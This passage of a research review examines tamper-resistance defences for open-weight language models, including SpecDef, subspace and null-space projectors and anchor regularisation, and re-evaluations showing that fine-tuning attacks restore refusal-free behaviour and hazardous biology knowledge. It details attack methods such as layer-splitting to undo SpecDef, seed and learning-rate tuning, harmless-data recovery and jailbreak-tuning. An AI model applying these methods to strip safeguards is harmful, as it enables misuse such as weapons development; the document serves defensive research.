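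The defender applies SpecDef once, before release. Altering ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds. Treating every layer roughly doubles the size of the model, so the main experiments inflated the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Ordinary ability barely changed, as expected from the cancellation. Even at α = 1 billion, scores on MMLU and three other standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the original model's.

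### Relearning hazardous biology

For the main test, Rosati and colleagues took versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other teams had defended, trained them on 1,020 of WMDP's biology questions, and measured accuracy on 255 others. Training stopped when accuracy passed 60%, when the model became twice as bad at predicting ordinary text (which they counted as divergence), or after 510 steps. They added SpecDef, with α = 10,000, to a model already treated with ELM, an unlearning method that suppresses selected knowledge. GradDiff in the table is another unlearning method.

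| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Steps to 60% at rate 10⁻⁶ | At 5 × 10⁻⁶ | At 10⁻⁵ | At 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 48.2 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 20.4 | 120 | 33 | 23 | 20 |
| RepNoise | 32.5 | Not reached | 40 | 30 | 33 |
| TAR | 29.0 | Not reached | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| GradDiff | 22.7 | Not reached | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| ELM with SpecDef | 20.4 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |

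The figures are averages over three runs, and the 223 for GradDiff includes one run that reached the 510-step limit. Several defences resisted the attack at the lowest learning rate, but none of the earlier ones resisted it at every rate. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that TAR withstood hundreds of steps. In these tests it did so only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, where accuracy ended at 30.7%. An attacker who tried a few learning rates would have found one that worked within minutes.

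The 60% target is higher than the undefended model's starting score, so this attack did more than recover lost knowledge. Some of the gain probably came from learning how the exam works, since the training and test questions came from the same collection. The comparison between defences is therefore more informative than the absolute scores.

With SpecDef, every run had broken the model by the first check, at ten steps. Accuracy ended below 20%, worse than guessing. Rosati and colleagues count a broken model as a successful defence, but the attacker still has the released file and can start again with other settings. The experiment leaves out learning rates below 10⁻⁶ because even the undefended model learned too little at those rates within 510 steps, so it provides little evidence about a slow attack that runs for much longer.

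### Harmful fine-tuning and the size of the multiplier

SpecDef was less effective against fine-tuning that removes refusals. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmful answers from BeaverTails, at five learning rates, until a classifier flagged more than 60% of its answers as harmful. With α = 10,000, at four of the five rates, at least one of the three runs reached that level without diverging. Those runs took 10 to 20 steps, while the undefended model needed 63 to 293 at the same rates. Every run diverged only when α was raised to 1 million, where harmful scores were below 5%.

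A multiplier that is too small can therefore help the attacker. Rosati and colleagues explain that inflated weights produce larger gradients, which speed up training until the steps become so large that training diverges. Their classifier sometimes flags garbled text as harmful, so a few of the attacker's apparent successes may have been partly damaged models. A defender could avoid the problem by choosing a very large multiplier α, since benchmark scores hardly change, but would have to test that choice on each kind of training.

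Results were much the same for a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Without the defense, it took 193 to 580 steps of LoRA training to become harmful. At α = 1,000, some runs still made it harmful, and did so faster than without the defense, but at α = 10,000 every run diverged.

### Optimisers that take account of curvature

The obvious remedy for the two-weight example at the start is to use a different step size for each direction. Newton's method does this by dividing out the curvature, but it needs the whole Hessian, so practical optimisers approximate the Hessian instead. Rosati and colleagues tried two of these optimisers, Sophia and AdaHessian, and also Muon, which evens out the size of an update across its main directions.

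On the biology test, Sophia failed in every run at α = 1,000 and AdaHessian in every run at α = 10,000. Muon did best, reaching 62% accuracy in 140 steps at α = 1,000 and its highest learning rate, compared with the 316 steps it needed without SpecDef. At α = 100,000, it diverged in every run.

An experiment on a small network, trained to separate two intertwined spirals, helps to explain these failures. The team computed the network's full Hessian and found most of the new curvature in the off-diagonal parts, which describe how weights in different layers affect one another. Sophia and AdaHessian estimate only the diagonal, so they miss most of this curvature. SpecDef also reduced the best learning rate for Adam, a common optimiser, from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁷ in this network, and Adam's accuracy fell from 81% to 65%. Newton's method reached only 62% both before and after SpecDef, so this result is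 weak evidence about how well SpecDef works against it.

The theory is weaker here too. The speed of Newton's method depends on how quickly the curvature changes from point to point. Rosati and colleagues show that inflating the weights allows this rate of change to increase, but they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee an increase.

### A lock against every kind of training

SpecDef cannot distinguish harmful training data from harmless data, so honest users who train the altered layers face the same curvature as attackers. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues presented this as the purpose in an earlier workshop paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. They called the method a lock on training for any task and compared it with digital rights management, the technical locks on music and films that the law forbids people to break.

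SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning. The later paper lists this as a limitation, and it is a serious one, because adapting a model is one of the main reasons for wanting its weights. Rosati and colleagues still see a use for SpecDef where nobody is attacking, such as stopping people from removing refusals by accident. But people who remove refusals by accident are fine-tuning for another purpose, which SpecDef also blocks. They would have to remove SpecDef first, and would then have no protection against the accident. To protect them, SpecDef would have to slow only harmful training. Rosati and colleagues suggest tying particular singular values to particular kinds of data, but they haven't built such a version.

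### The price of undoing it

Their negative theorem concerns an attacker who knows that the defender has inflated the curvature. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a model with n layers. For any whole number k, the attacker can convert the model into an equivalent one whose largest singular value is at most

M^(1/k),

by adding no more than (k − 1)n layers. The model becomes about k times as large. With M = 10,000 and k = 4, the largest singular value falls to 10.

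The defender can't prevent this by choosing a larger M. Squaring M to 100 million only doubles the k needed to get back to 10, from 4 to 8. The usual 32-bit number format also limits M to about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so k = 39 would always be enough. For a large model, though, a 39-fold increase in size would still be very expensive.

These are upper limits, and attacking SpecDef itself takes much less work. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can merge each pair of layers back into one, which makes the model smaller. The theorem matters more for any later method that hides the inflation well enough to prevent this merging.

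A second theorem generalises the result. It assumes a feed-forward network with inputs of limited size, and activation functions that have limited slopes and curvatures and don't magnify differences between inputs. In such a network, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit, so any defence that depends on unlimited curvature must change the weights, and the attack applies to it. Rosati and colleagues argue that the parts of a Transformer meet these conditions closely enough, and that only a very unusual design would be an exception.

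In one passage they extend the result to any method that maximises the time harmful training takes, but their appendix doesn't support this. The singular values they found for RepNoise, TAR and other earlier defences closely matched those of the undefended model, and none was above about 15. These defences don't inflate curvature, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The earlier defences have a different weakness. Rosati and colleagues suspect that they work by making the loss unusually flat in the directions that harmful training uses, so that steps of ordinary size make little progress. To test this, they slightly raised the curvature in seven defended models that had withstood 510 steps of training at a low learning rate. Six then passed 60% accuracy on the biology questions, after an average of 23 to 196 steps depending on the model. The seventh, TAR, reached an average of 51%, with at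 least one run diverging. Sophia, which had failed against SpecDef, passed 60% on all six of the earlier defences it was tried on, within 86 steps on average. These results are good evidence that the defences are brittle, but they come from experiments on particular models and don't rule out a better defence of the same type.

### The attack in practice

Rosati and colleagues first checked the theorem on a single altered layer of Llama-3.1-8B, again with the biology questions.

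| Layers added | α = 100,000 | α = 1 million | α = 1 billion |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 0 | Diverged | Diverged | Diverged |
| 1 | 62% after 130 steps | Diverged | Diverged |
| 2 | 61% after 80 steps | 60% after 100 steps | Diverged |
| 3 | 61% after 30 steps | 61% after 30 steps | 61% after 30 steps |

The results fit the formula well. Adding one layer corresponds to k = 2, which reduces a multiplier of 100,000 to about 316, and training recovers. The same layer reduces a multiplier of 1 million only to 1,000, and training still diverges. Three layers reduce a multiplier of 1 billion to about 178, which is low enough for training to recover.

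Undoing SpecDef takes more memory and time when the defender has altered every layer, because moderately large values in many layers multiply together. Rosati and colleagues tested this on SmolLM2-360M-Instruct, a small model. Ordinary fine-tuning removed its refusals within ten steps. SpecDef increased the model from 360 million to 876 million parameters. To undo the defense, the attacker then had to enlarge the defended model by a factor of about four for α = 100,000, six for 1 million and ten for 10 million. In the most demanding case, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

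A single ordinary graphics card can handle that. The same growth in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would put the attack out of reach of most individuals, but not of a company or a government. Rosati and colleagues similarly write that such costs wouldn't stop states that want to develop weapons.

A method that the theorem doesn't cover would have to protect the model through something other than high curvature. It might remove knowledge that the attacker can't easily replace, or make each training step require more memory and computation instead of making the steps small. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple, takes the second approach. It replaces parts of the model with deeper networks that imitate them, so that training needs disproportionately more memory and computation than running the model does. It reports experiments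 in which the defence withstood attackers who knew exactly how it worked. The defence still only increases the resources an attack requires. For guarantees against determined attackers, Rosati and colleagues point to hardware that verifies what it is running and to encryption that permits only chosen computations, both of which require more than publishing a file of weights.

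## Whether harmful changes can be confined to a few directions

Spectral deformation slows both harmful and harmless training in the layers it alters. A subspace defence can be more selective, but only if the defender can find directions that harmful training requires and harmless training does not. Proponents cite evidence that refusals depend on a small part of a model. Critics reply that a model with billions of weights can reach the same behaviour in too many ways for anyone to block them all.

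A model's refusals may depend on a few weights, so that damaging those weights removes the refusals, but changes elsewhere in the model may also override them. If so, a defence that protects only those few weights would fail. Most of the evidence that refusals are localised doesn't rule this out.

### Evidence that safety is concentrated

The best-known result comes from a 2024 study, *Assessing the brittleness of safety alignment via pruning and low-rank modifications*. Removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety, while removing a random 3% had almost no effect, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. But Ponkshe and colleagues point out that the same study found that freezing the critical regions during fine-tuning did not preserve safety. The model's refusals therefore depended on those weights, but training could still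 defeat the refusals by changing other weights.

Springer and colleagues tested whether a few directions dominate the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's answers. They computed gradients on 100 safe answers and compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers. A few directions did dominate, but this is partly a result of the method, because the Fisher matrix can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues if each answer contributes one gradient. They also note that neural networks typically have a few dominant directions, so the pattern isn't specific to safety.

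Their second test is more informative. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and measured how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice produced about as much overlap as openly harmful data, and ordinary datasets mostly produced less. With LoRA, overlap didn't clearly predict harmfulness. The overlap score also grows with the square of the update's size, so some of the difference between datasets may reflect how far each one moved the weights.

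The "narrow safety basin" behind AsFT is based on comparing the alignment direction with a harmful one. In Llama-2-7B, Yang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the two, compared with 0.0085 between the alignment direction and a random one. They conclude that harmful updates lie almost entirely outside the alignment direction. They also derived directions from harmless data, but their table omits the similarities for those directions. A defender would need those figures to distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones.

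Concentration may also vary between models. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models, which screen prompts for other systems, on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Granite Guardian's refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and 77% of the change in its activations lay within 32 directions they had identified as safety-related. They blame the collapse on this concentration. However, all of Granite Guardian's replies to the 20 test prompts became incoherent, so the training may simply have broken the model.

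WildGuard is a harder case for defenders. Its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5% even though harmful and harmless prompts became slightly easier to tell apart in its activations, so keeping them distinguishable would not have been enough to preserve its refusals.

### Tests of the alignment subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues made the missing comparison with harmless training, using five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They took the strongest directions in the difference between the aligned and base weights as the candidate safety subspace, then fine-tuned each aligned model separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful examples.

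The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace was about the same for harmful and useful updates, and random subspaces gave similar shares. The share grew in proportion to the number of directions in the subspace. If the subspace were specific to safety, the share should have been larger for harmful updates.

The directions did differ in their effect on behaviour. Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the part of each update that lay in a quarter of the available directions. The table shows the resulting accuracy on GSM8K and harmfulness, which GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5.

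| Model | Accuracy before and after the full maths update (%) | With the top alignment directions | With random directions | Harmfulness before and after the full harmful update | With the top alignment directions | With random directions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 13, 36 | 21 | 17 | 2.80, 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 47, 61 | 53 | 50 | 1.55, 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
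| Qwen-2.5 3B | 61, 72 | 64 | 63 | 1.47, 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2 7B | 20, 30 | 24 | 23 | 1.74, 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 74, 81 | 74 | 75 | 1.30, 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the alignment directions amplify useful and harmful learning equally, so they are just directions in which any training is effective. This fits the results for the two smallest models well. In Llama-2 7B, however, the alignment directions accounted for more than a third of the rise in harmfulness and random directions for only a tenth, while accuracy differed by one point. The results for the larger models are compatible with some connection between the alignment directions and safety, but not with a subspace that harmless training does not need.

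Ponkshe and colleagues next ran an experiment closer to what a defence has to do. They trained on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful data, then tried to remove the harmful part by projection, which lowered both accuracy and harmfulness. In Llama-2 7B, the full update raised accuracy from 20% to 30% and harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08. When a projection kept half the directions, accuracy was 25% or 26% and harmfulness was between 2.09 and 2.15, whether they chose the half by its importance in the alignment update or at random. Shrinking the update removed more of the harm than of the benefit, and the choice of directions made little difference. This supports the suspicion that a penalty like AsFT's works largely by limiting how far the weights move.

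A safety subspace might still exist outside the alignment difference. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the main directions of different updates, using a measure of overlap that is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. If two ten-dimensional subspaces share three directions and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is 0.3. Alignment and harmful training have opposite effects on safety, so if there are safety directions, their updates should share them. But their overlap was not the largest in any layer of any model, and useful and harmful updates overlapped more.

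The useful and harmful updates both came from short training runs on the same model with the same settings, which may explain some of their similarity. In a variant of the test that reduces this problem, Ponkshe and colleagues themselves trained the base models on safe answers, and found that the resulting update overlapped more with mathematics training than with harmful training.

Ponkshe and colleagues' last experiment compared the activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts and two sets of 5,000 harmful prompts. The two harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics set. From this and their earlier results, they conclude that safety "is not linearly separable", which goes further than the measurement allows. For example, harmful prompts could produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and harmless ones (−1, 0) and (−2, 0). Both sets span the same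 line, so their overlap is 1, but a linear classifier can separate them perfectly.

Because of the overlap, a defence can also block harmless fine-tuning. In this example, a null-space projector that kept the layer's response to the harmful prompts fixed would cancel every update along the line, so the layer could no longer change its response to the harmless prompts either.

Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a single direction can control refusal in a given model, as experiments that add or remove such a direction have shown. They object to treating it as a subspace that is specific to safety and remains stable under further training. This objection applies most directly to Safe LoRA, which builds its projection from the alignment difference. It applies less directly to GuardSpace, which uses the inputs each layer receives when the model processes harmful prompts and doesn't require locating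 safety in the weights.

### Many routes to the same behaviour

Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Anchor* that constraints on a model's parameters fail because the parameters are redundant, so that training can satisfy the constraint and still lower the loss on harmful answers in another way. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B in three experiments.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73, while the distance went from 0.90 to 0.88. The weights had moved around the original weights at a nearly constant distance. In two dimensions, for example, (0.9, 0) and (0, 0.9) are equally far from the origin but about 1.3 apart. A large model has vastly more possible weight settings at the same distance, and some of them are harmful.

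A tighter limit might have stopped the harmful training, but it would probably have stopped useful learning too. Harmless training on film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, over twice as far as the harmful training needed.

Lu and colleagues next penalised changes in the model's internal representations across all layers. From step 120 to step 480, the average change stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Harmless training again caused a larger change. These results weaken the explanation behind Vaccine, which attributes lost refusals to the size of this change. The average over all layers can stay constant even if the few features that matter for a refusal change completely.

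The third experiment tested whether harmful training needs particular directions at all. For each adapted layer, Lu and colleagues restricted the update to

ΔW = BAᵀ,

where A is a random vector that stays fixed and only the vector B can be trained. The layer can therefore respond to its input only through one randomly chosen combination of the input numbers. They tried eight random choices, and all eight runs restored harmful behaviour, with harmful scores above 65. The cosine similarity between any two of the resulting updates was below 0.01 in size.

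Two propositions explain the results. The similarity between two such updates is

cos(ΔW₁, ΔW₂) = cos(B₁, B₂) × cos(A₁, A₂),

and random vectors with thousands of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the second factor is close to zero. The other proposition concerns the gradient for B, which is (∇L)A, where ∇L is the gradient for the full weight matrix. Unless ∇L is zero, a random A has no chance of making the product exactly zero. Some small change in B will therefore lower the harmful loss. As Lu and colleagues acknowledge, this guarantees only that training can start, and the experiment has to show that it succeeds.

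The eight successes are good evidence that harmful training doesn't need specially chosen input directions. The low similarities between the updates are weaker evidence than they seem, because choosing A at random produces them whatever B is. All eight B vectors could point the same way, in which case every run pushed the layer's output in the same direction. A defence on the output side, such as SaLoRA, might then block all the runs. Lu and colleagues report the similarity of the complete updates but not of the B vectors, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happened.

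### Blocking directions and cancelling effects

Lu and colleagues extend their argument to defences that block a set of harmful directions. They assume that the blocked subspace is much smaller than the space of possible inputs, so a random update almost certainly has a useful part outside it. This is a sound objection to a defence that lists harmful directions and blocks them.

A null-space projector, by contrast, allows only changes that have no effect on the recorded harmful inputs. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) also notes that defences built on low-rank updates can impose quite different constraints.

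The earlier example with three inputs shows the difference. The recorded harmful activation is (1, 1, 0), another harmful prompt produces the activation (1, 0, 1), and a training update would add (2, 1, 1) to one row of the weights.

| Defence | What remains of the update | Shift for the recorded prompt | Shift for the other prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Blocks the listed direction (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
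| Null-space projector | (0.5, −0.5, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |

Blocking one direction leaves an update that still changes the response to both prompts. The projector cancels the whole effect of any proposed update on the recorded prompt, including each of the eight random ones. The unprotected random updates could change the model's response to harmful prompts because a random vector is almost never in the null space.

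The feasibility proposition fails here too. For a set of recorded activations X, the gradient for the layer's weights has the form GXᵀ, where G holds the gradients arriving at the layer's output. With the projector P in place, the gradient for B becomes

GXᵀPA = G(PX)ᵀA = 0,

because PX = 0. Training on the recorded activations can't change B at all, whatever A is. The proposition requires a gradient that isn't zero, and an exact projector makes it zero.

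The redundancy argument still applies where the projector is incomplete. In the table, the unrecorded prompt shifts by 1.5, and an attacker could exploit that by training on similar prompts. An approximate null space also lets through small effects that long training may enlarge. The dispute is therefore about how many kinds of harmful prompt a projector can cover before it leaves too little room for useful learning. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts share many activation directions, which suggests that wide coverage will limit useful learning considerably.

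Springer and colleagues make a different objection, that a fixed projection protects only at the start of training. Suppose that one weight, a, serves the user's task, another, s, affects safety, and the task loss is −a − as. Both weights start at zero, so at first the gradient moves only a. As a grows, the gradient starts to move s too. After a short time t, a is about t and s is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is s², it grows as t⁴/4, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

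Springer and colleagues prove the same fourth-power growth for a large model under certain conditions on its curvature. Their theorem helps explain how harmless training can suddenly damage safety, but it describes training without a projector. In the example, a projector that discards every change to s keeps s at zero however long training lasts. They add that the sensitive directions may turn as the other weights change. That is a plausible problem for a projector based on curvature at the starting point, but their experiments don't test one. The exact GuardSpace equation doesn't rely on that curvature.

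The closest existing test is GuardSpace's own comparison, in which removing the projector eliminated nearly all the protection. Zhang and colleagues also found that attack success stayed near its lowest level over eight passes through the data with the projector, but rose above 20% after six or seven passes without it. However, harmful examples made up at most 20% of the data in their tests of different mixtures. Lu and colleagues did not include GuardSpace or any other null-space method in their comparisons.

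A decisive experiment would put the projector in every trained layer and train on harmful data alone for 50 passes, the number Lu and colleagues used in their longest runs. It would repeat their random rank-one updates and also let both LoRA matrices train freely. The researchers would measure the harmful score separately on the recorded prompts and on kinds of harm the projector had not covered. They would also need a control that kept the same number of random directions, since Ponkshe and colleagues' results show that shrinking an update by itself reduces harm.

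If the score rose on the recorded prompts, the approximation would be letting through changes it was meant to block. If it rose only on the new kinds of harm, the projector's coverage would be too narrow. A low score on both would show that redundant parameters don't defeat this type of defence, provided that the model could still learn a harmless task and the random control became harmful.

### Anchoring the final hidden state

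Lu and colleagues' own remedy is to leave the parameters free and constrain the place where all the routes meet. A language model chooses each token by comparing its final hidden state h with a vector wₜ for every token t in its vocabulary:

score(t) = hᵀwₜ.

However the earlier layers change, the model will still begin with a refusal if h stays where it was. Their method, safety bottleneck regularisation, records the final hidden state of the original model on a few harmful prompts, called anchors. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty for moving away from them:

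L = L_task + λ × average of ‖h(x) − h_original(x)‖² over the anchors x.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on four tasks, with 10% harmful examples in the data, and used eight anchors.

| Method | Average harmful score (%) | Average task performance (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.70 | 78.07 |
| Vaccine | 62.53 | 73.34 |
| Booster | 62.33 | 73.66 |
| Lisa (limits distance from the safe weights) | 52.45 | 73.50 |
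| DeepAlign (constrains the first few output tokens) | 25.10 | 76.04 |
| Safety bottleneck regularisation | 5.68 | 78.17 |

The comparison puts Vaccine and Booster at a disadvantage because they only prepare the model before fine-tuning, while the new method corrects it at every step. But the new method also clearly outperformed Lisa and DeepAlign, which do act during fine-tuning, and it remained effective over 50 passes through the data.

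The constraint's effect depends heavily on its layer. The harmful score was 76.8 with the penalty on layer 2, 55.9 with the same penalty on layer 30, and 5.8 with it on layer 32, the last layer. This is some of the best evidence for the redundancy argument, because the two unconstrained layers after layer 30 were enough to restore most of the harmful behaviour.

A single anchor reduced the score from 67.8 to about 6. Lu and colleagues explain that harmful prompts cluster together in the final hidden state, so holding one in place also holds its neighbours. The unseen harmful prompts were at an average distance of about 2.5 from the anchor, and the harmless ones at about 6.8. The method therefore depends on a form of localisation, in the final activations instead of the weights. However, the harmless prompts in that measurement were all film-review classifications, which differ from the harmful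 questions in format as well as intent. Harmless questions with similar wording would better test whether the clustering is related to harm.

The penalty also covers only the last token of each anchor prompt, which determines how the answer begins. As with GuardSpace, it does not restrict changes at later tokens.

Lu and colleagues designed the method for a fine-tuning service. Like the other training-time constraints, it works only if whoever runs the training includes it. In their tests on film reviews, setting λ to zero brought the harmful score back to 67.8.

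## Whether resistance survives longer and more varied fine-tuning

Teams that build defences into a model's weights have mostly tested them against attacks they chose themselves. When other researchers changed those attacks slightly, ran them for longer or tuned them to each model, most of the reported resistance disappeared.

### Small changes to the attack

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) re-examined two defences, RepNoise and TAR, by attacking the defended models that their developers had published. They chose these two because both teams of developers had stated clearly what kinds of attack they were defending against. Qi, Wei and colleagues mostly kept their tests within those limits.

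The original RepNoise code presented the harmful examples in the same order every time, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else and ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of their results, so Rosati and colleagues had reported their experiment correctly. But at two of the three learning rates, the most successful run made the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat.

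TAR was just as sensitive to chance. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two 1,000-step attacks completely failed to restore hazardous biology knowledge and that a third raised accuracy to about 45%. With five random seeds per attack, each attack's best run passed 60%, compared with about 70% for the original model. In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) similarly found that TAR gave more protection than no safeguard, but that the same attack succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others.

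This kind of variation helps the attacker, who can keep the best result. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five on average, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − 0.8ᵏ,

which is 67% for five runs and 99% for twenty.

The random seed also affects which defence looks best. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* compares RepNoise with the paper's own method, BECON. In one setting, RepNoise did better with the first seed, with a harmful score of 15.7% against BECON's 27.5%. With two further seeds, RepNoise scored 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON stayed near 25%. Rosati and colleagues had acknowledged RepNoise's sensitivity to the seed in an appendix. With one seed, it withstood three passes through the harmful data at the highest of their main learning rates, and with another it failed in the first pass. They gave this variation as their reason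 for not reporting averages over seeds.

Attacks on both defences became more consistent and generally more successful when Qi and colleagues switched from the two teams' own code to a widely used training library. They found that the RepNoise attack code had computed the loss on the prompts and on the filler that pads texts to equal length, as well as on the answers. Training partly on filler makes an attack weaker than it needs to be. They also found that about three quarters of the test questions appeared in the data for both the defence and the attack, which could have favoured either side.

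Some attacks on TAR may have failed because the first updates damaged the model before it could learn anything. The gradients were extremely large, which made the loss jump sharply in the first few steps. A learning-rate schedule with a gentler start, a common precaution against unstable training, largely removed the jump, and the attack then recovered most of the hazardous knowledge every time. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* argues that earlier defences work by making the loss unusually flat. TAR's large initial gradients don't fit that explanation, and TAR was also the exception in the paper's own test.

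The original results also showed another weakness. Tamirisa and colleagues had found that LoRA training largely broke TAR, but their headline figure averaged 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA in the version that Qi and colleagues examined. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two raised it to 65%, the average would be 32.5%, which looks safe even though an attacker needs only one attack that works. Twenty of the 28 attacks were also variations of the same training on the same dataset, so the average gave that type of attack far more weight than any other.

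### Recovery without harmful data

Some of the hazardous knowledge was accessible without an attack. The first TAR model for biosecurity scored close to chance on hazardous biology questions in the standard exam format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama-3's chat format and took the answers from its full replies, the model scored above 45%. A second version no longer had this weakness, but it had become oversensitive to harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues also found that TAR models answered some harmful requests on other subjects that the original model would have refused.

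Fine-tuning on data with no harmful content weakened both defences. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's ability to answer harmful questions. The TAR model regained most of its accuracy on hazardous biology after training on text that the defence was designed not to affect. The training data didn't contain the hazardous knowledge, so the models must still have had it in their weights.

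This is better evidence than Rosati and colleagues' experiment with an untrained model that RepNoise does more than remove information, because harmless training, unlike harmful training, can't teach a model to imitate harmful text. Before claiming to have removed information from a model, a developer should therefore try to recover it by training on unrelated data.

### The same attack for three epochs

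A defender might respond by fixing the flaws that Qi and colleagues found. Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens to an initially effective defence when the attacker keeps training. They kept the data, objective and settings the same throughout each run, so a cleverer attack could not explain any failure.

They tested six defences: Vaccine, VAA, Booster, CTRAP, SDD and SAM-unlearning. SAM-unlearning suppresses harmful answers while preparing the model for small changes to its weights. They applied each defence to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β, then fine-tuned each defended model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Each run lasted three epochs, or 3,375 steps. They used three learning rates, which gave 72 runs on defended models and 12 on undefended models for comparison.

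At 21 points in each run, the model answered 1,000 new harmful prompts, and a StrongREJECT evaluator scored the answers. Capability was measured as the model's average accuracy on 600 questions from four standard exams.

All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Their harmfulness scores rose by 0.372 on average, with individual rises from 0.022 to 0.520. Because a rise of 0.022 hardly helps an attacker, comparing final scores with those of undefended models is more informative than counting rises. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model at 0.528. The defences didn't delay the attack much either. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

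Results on the other models were more varied. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
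| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

With Vaccine, the attacker got a more harmful model that also scored higher on the exams. CTRAP is a self-destruction defence, but the attack lowered the model's exam score by only about an eighth. Qwen3 with VAA lost much more of its capability, and its score of 0.255 is close to guessing. Even in that case, an attacker could have stopped earlier and kept the most useful checkpoint.

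VAA on Zephyr is the clearest exception, because harmfulness stayed low at all three learning rates. But the defended model scored 0.425 for capability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the original. StrongREJECT gives low scores to vague or unconvincing answers, so some of the apparent protection may reflect the defended model's lower capability.

Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack with a single seed. Chance is unlikely to explain the pattern across 72 runs, but any single successful defence needs repeating, given how much the results for RepNoise and TAR varied. The study used one dataset and one objective, and three epochs is still a limited training budget. It tested six defences, which did not include RepNoise, TAR or SEAM, and used the capability questions to choose the settings for four of them. It also can't show how short a successful attack could be, because the learning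 rate was still rising at the early checkpoints, and an attacker in a hurry would have planned a shorter run.

The design favoured the defenders in one respect because the data for building the defences included other examples from BeaverTails, which also supplied the attack data and the test prompts. A real attacker could use harmful data of a kind the defender had never seen.

### Tuning the attack to each model

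A determined attacker would also try more than three learning rates. *TamperBench*, which Hossain and colleagues presented at the KDD conference in August 2026, searched for the best settings for each attack on each model. It covered 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had defended and published. News reports later that month that any open-weight model can be made harmful without losing ability were based on this study.

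Two of the nine attacks fine-tuned the model on harmless text to imitate accidental damage. Three used harmful data: one trained all the weights, one used LoRA, and one trained on a French translation. Three used forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed framing to the harmful training examples so that the model learns to comply when the framing is present. The last, an embedding attack, adjusts the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model without changing the weights.

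For the eight fine-tuning attacks, Hossain and colleagues used software that chose the settings for each of the 40 trials based on earlier results. They then reported the most harmful trial that stayed within their limit on how much MMLU-Pro accuracy the model could lose. They did not tune the embedding attack because each run took seven or eight times as much compute.

| Harmful fine-tuning attack | Average StrongREJECT score across the 21 models |
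|---|---:|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Training all the weights | 0.82 |
| LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| French-language training | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | 0.76 |

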